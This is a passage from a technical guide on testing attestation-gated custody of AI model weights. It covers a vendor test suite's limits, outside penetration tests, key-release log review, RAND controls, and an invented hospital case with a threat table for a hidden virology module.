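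The model passes if its best score stays below the limit throughout the budget. A larger attack could still succeed, particularly if the score was still rising at the end. A model that fails needs stricter training or encryption of the whole file. The retrained copy may have the dangerous ability, so testers should guard it as carefully as the unit and erase it afterwards.

### What it means to pass the Weight Custody Manifest's tests

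The Weight Custody Manifest, OPAQUE's format for key-release rules, has a public suite of 91 test cases. Pogorelec reports that all of them pass, with 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. According to Siddique's Agentic AI Foundation article, the tests cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model is running, and the origins of models derived from other models.

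The suite uses synthetic evidence, including processor reports whose signatures trace to artificial roots instead of the manufacturer's root certificate. A pass therefore shows that the software applies the protocol's rules correctly to evidence in the form it expects. The suite also skips cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, so a broker that accepted every forged GPU signature could still pass all 91 cases.

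Real evidence can also change format. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record that a firmware update in October 2025 made its AMD SEV-SNP machines produce version 4 attestation reports, which could break software written for version 3. A test suite that used only stored version 3 reports would have kept passing while real servers failed attestation.

Siddique ran the suite on version 0.28.2 of the project's software and calls the result "a reference self-test, not independent certification." If the project's developers misunderstood a security requirement, they could have made the same mistake in both the software and the tests.

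Separately from the public suite, OPAQUE reports runs on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. These runs suggest that the protocol works with genuine attestation reports, which the public suite can't show. A customer should ask which refusals OPAQUE also tested on that hardware, then repeat those tests on its own servers, because their firmware and settings may differ.

OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is good evidence that the published kit matches its source code. But it doesn't show that the code is secure, and it doesn't cover the serving program that a developer adds.

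### Evidence to request from outside

The customer and the developer should each ask for evidence produced at least partly by someone other than the gate's supplier. An outside reviewer should repeat the source review and the reproducible build of the serving software. NVIDIA also mentions a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and helps the developer check whether a newly discovered flaw affects an approved version.

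In a *penetration test*, specialists try to break into the system. Their contract should give them administrator access to the host, because the main threat the gate is supposed to withstand is a hostile host operator. A test that stops at the hospital's firewall would miss that threat. Their report should name the hardware and software versions and any flaws that remain. The security firm CENSUS, in *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, examined whether attestation works consistently across Intel processors and H100 GPUs on Google Cloud. This kind of outside study is relevant, but a hospital with its own servers needs one that covers its own setup.

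Key-release logs show how people use the gate after testing. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists what these logs should record, including the virtual machine's identity, the measurement, the policy version, the decision, the time and the reason for any failure. The logs should not contain keys, prompts, answers or confidential model names. Someone outside the key-release team should compare the log with the server's history. If a server started four times in a month but the broker logged five releases at startup, the extra release needs an explanation.

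*Deploy*, by the research organisation RAND, lists controls for the surrounding systems. The right-hand column below gives a possible way to check each one at a gated site.

| RAND's control | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Restrict access to weights by role and privilege | Remove an employee's permission and confirm that their next request fails |
| Encrypt weights at rest and in transit | Search storage and recorded network traffic for the marker |
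| Verify weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures | Alter a header and a tensor, and confirm that the loader rejects both |
| Separate systems that process weights from others | Try to reach the server's administrative connections from an office computer |
| Use badges, guards and surveillance | Open a server case during an agreed exercise and see who responds |
| Scan for vulnerabilities and install updates | Compare the latest scan with the versions the broker accepts |

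RAND also recommends storing weights on secure servers rather than on local devices, which would rule out laptops. Its list doesn't cover encryption while the model is running, so the attestation and memory tests remain necessary.

### When to repeat the tests

NVIDIA requires new tests, some that should succeed and some that should fail, whenever somebody updates the verifier, key broker or key vault. New firmware, drivers or serving software need new measurements and new approval. The announcement of a vulnerability can alone be reason to test again, such as Google Cloud's February 2026 report of one in Intel TDX firmware. Once a fix for such a flaw is available, the developer should confirm that the broker refuses servers that lack the fix.

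Testers should also rehearse an emergency. Many organisations have a *break-glass* procedure that gives staff extra powers during an outage. NVIDIA lets the operator use it to restart or replace the virtual machine, but not to obtain readable keys. If the repair changes a measured component, the broker should withhold the key until someone reviews and approves the new measurement. A hospital that first learns of this delay during a real outage will be under pressure to approve the change without a review, so it needs a second approved server or another way to work.

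### An invented case: a virology module at a hospital

Suppose a developer publishes a 70-billion-parameter core model and encrypts a separate virology module. A research hospital runs both on its own servers, using protected processors and GPUs. The developer's broker checks attestation, the hospital's account and a list of approved processors, and each approval lasts 24 hours. If the module made up the same share of the model as in the largest GRAM experiment, it would take up about 10 gigabytes. Nobody has tested GRAM on a model this large.

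The table assumes that the gate passes the eight tests and the searches for readable weights.

| Attacker | Effect of the gate | Supporting test | Further control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the encrypted module | Prevents decryption | Wrong measurement, relay, and searches of storage for keys | A core that passes the fine-tuning test |
| Host operator | Delays copying | GPU mode, memory-copying attempts and searches for plaintext | A site that the hospital doesn't control |
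| Authorised customer | Does not address misuse or imitation | None, since the renewal test shows only that access ends | Vetting, individual logins, a classifier and review of prompts |
| Insider who controls keys or policy | Does not address | One employee tries to approve a new measurement alone | Approval by two people and outside review of the logs |

The thief might find a backup drive containing the module. RAND recommends regular backups in secure locations. Backups of the module should hold only ciphertext, with the keys stored elsewhere. If the core fails the fine-tuning test, the thief doesn't need the module, and the developer shouldn't publish the core.

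The host operator is the hospital's own system administrator. The tests cover ordinary administrative tools but not physical attacks, and the hospital controls the guards and cameras that RAND recommends. If the module must never leak, the developer should therefore reject this deployment even if every test passes. The module could instead run in a data centre controlled by the developer or a trusted third party, with a second copy of the core. The hospital could keep the ordinary model and its patient records on site and send only virology questions to the data centre.

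The authorised customer includes every researcher the hospital allows to use the module. None of the eight tests covers harmful requests or distillation by these researchers, because the gate works normally in both cases. Moving the module to the data centre makes the controls in the table easier to enforce, because the hospital's administrator can no longer change the server.

The insider could be one of the developer's employees, who adds a measurement to the approved list. To test for this, an employee should try to approve a harmless unlisted program without a colleague's help. If the broker accepts it, one person can give away the module. If the broker requires a second approval, the insider needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, so the test should also check whether the second person reviews the program before signing.
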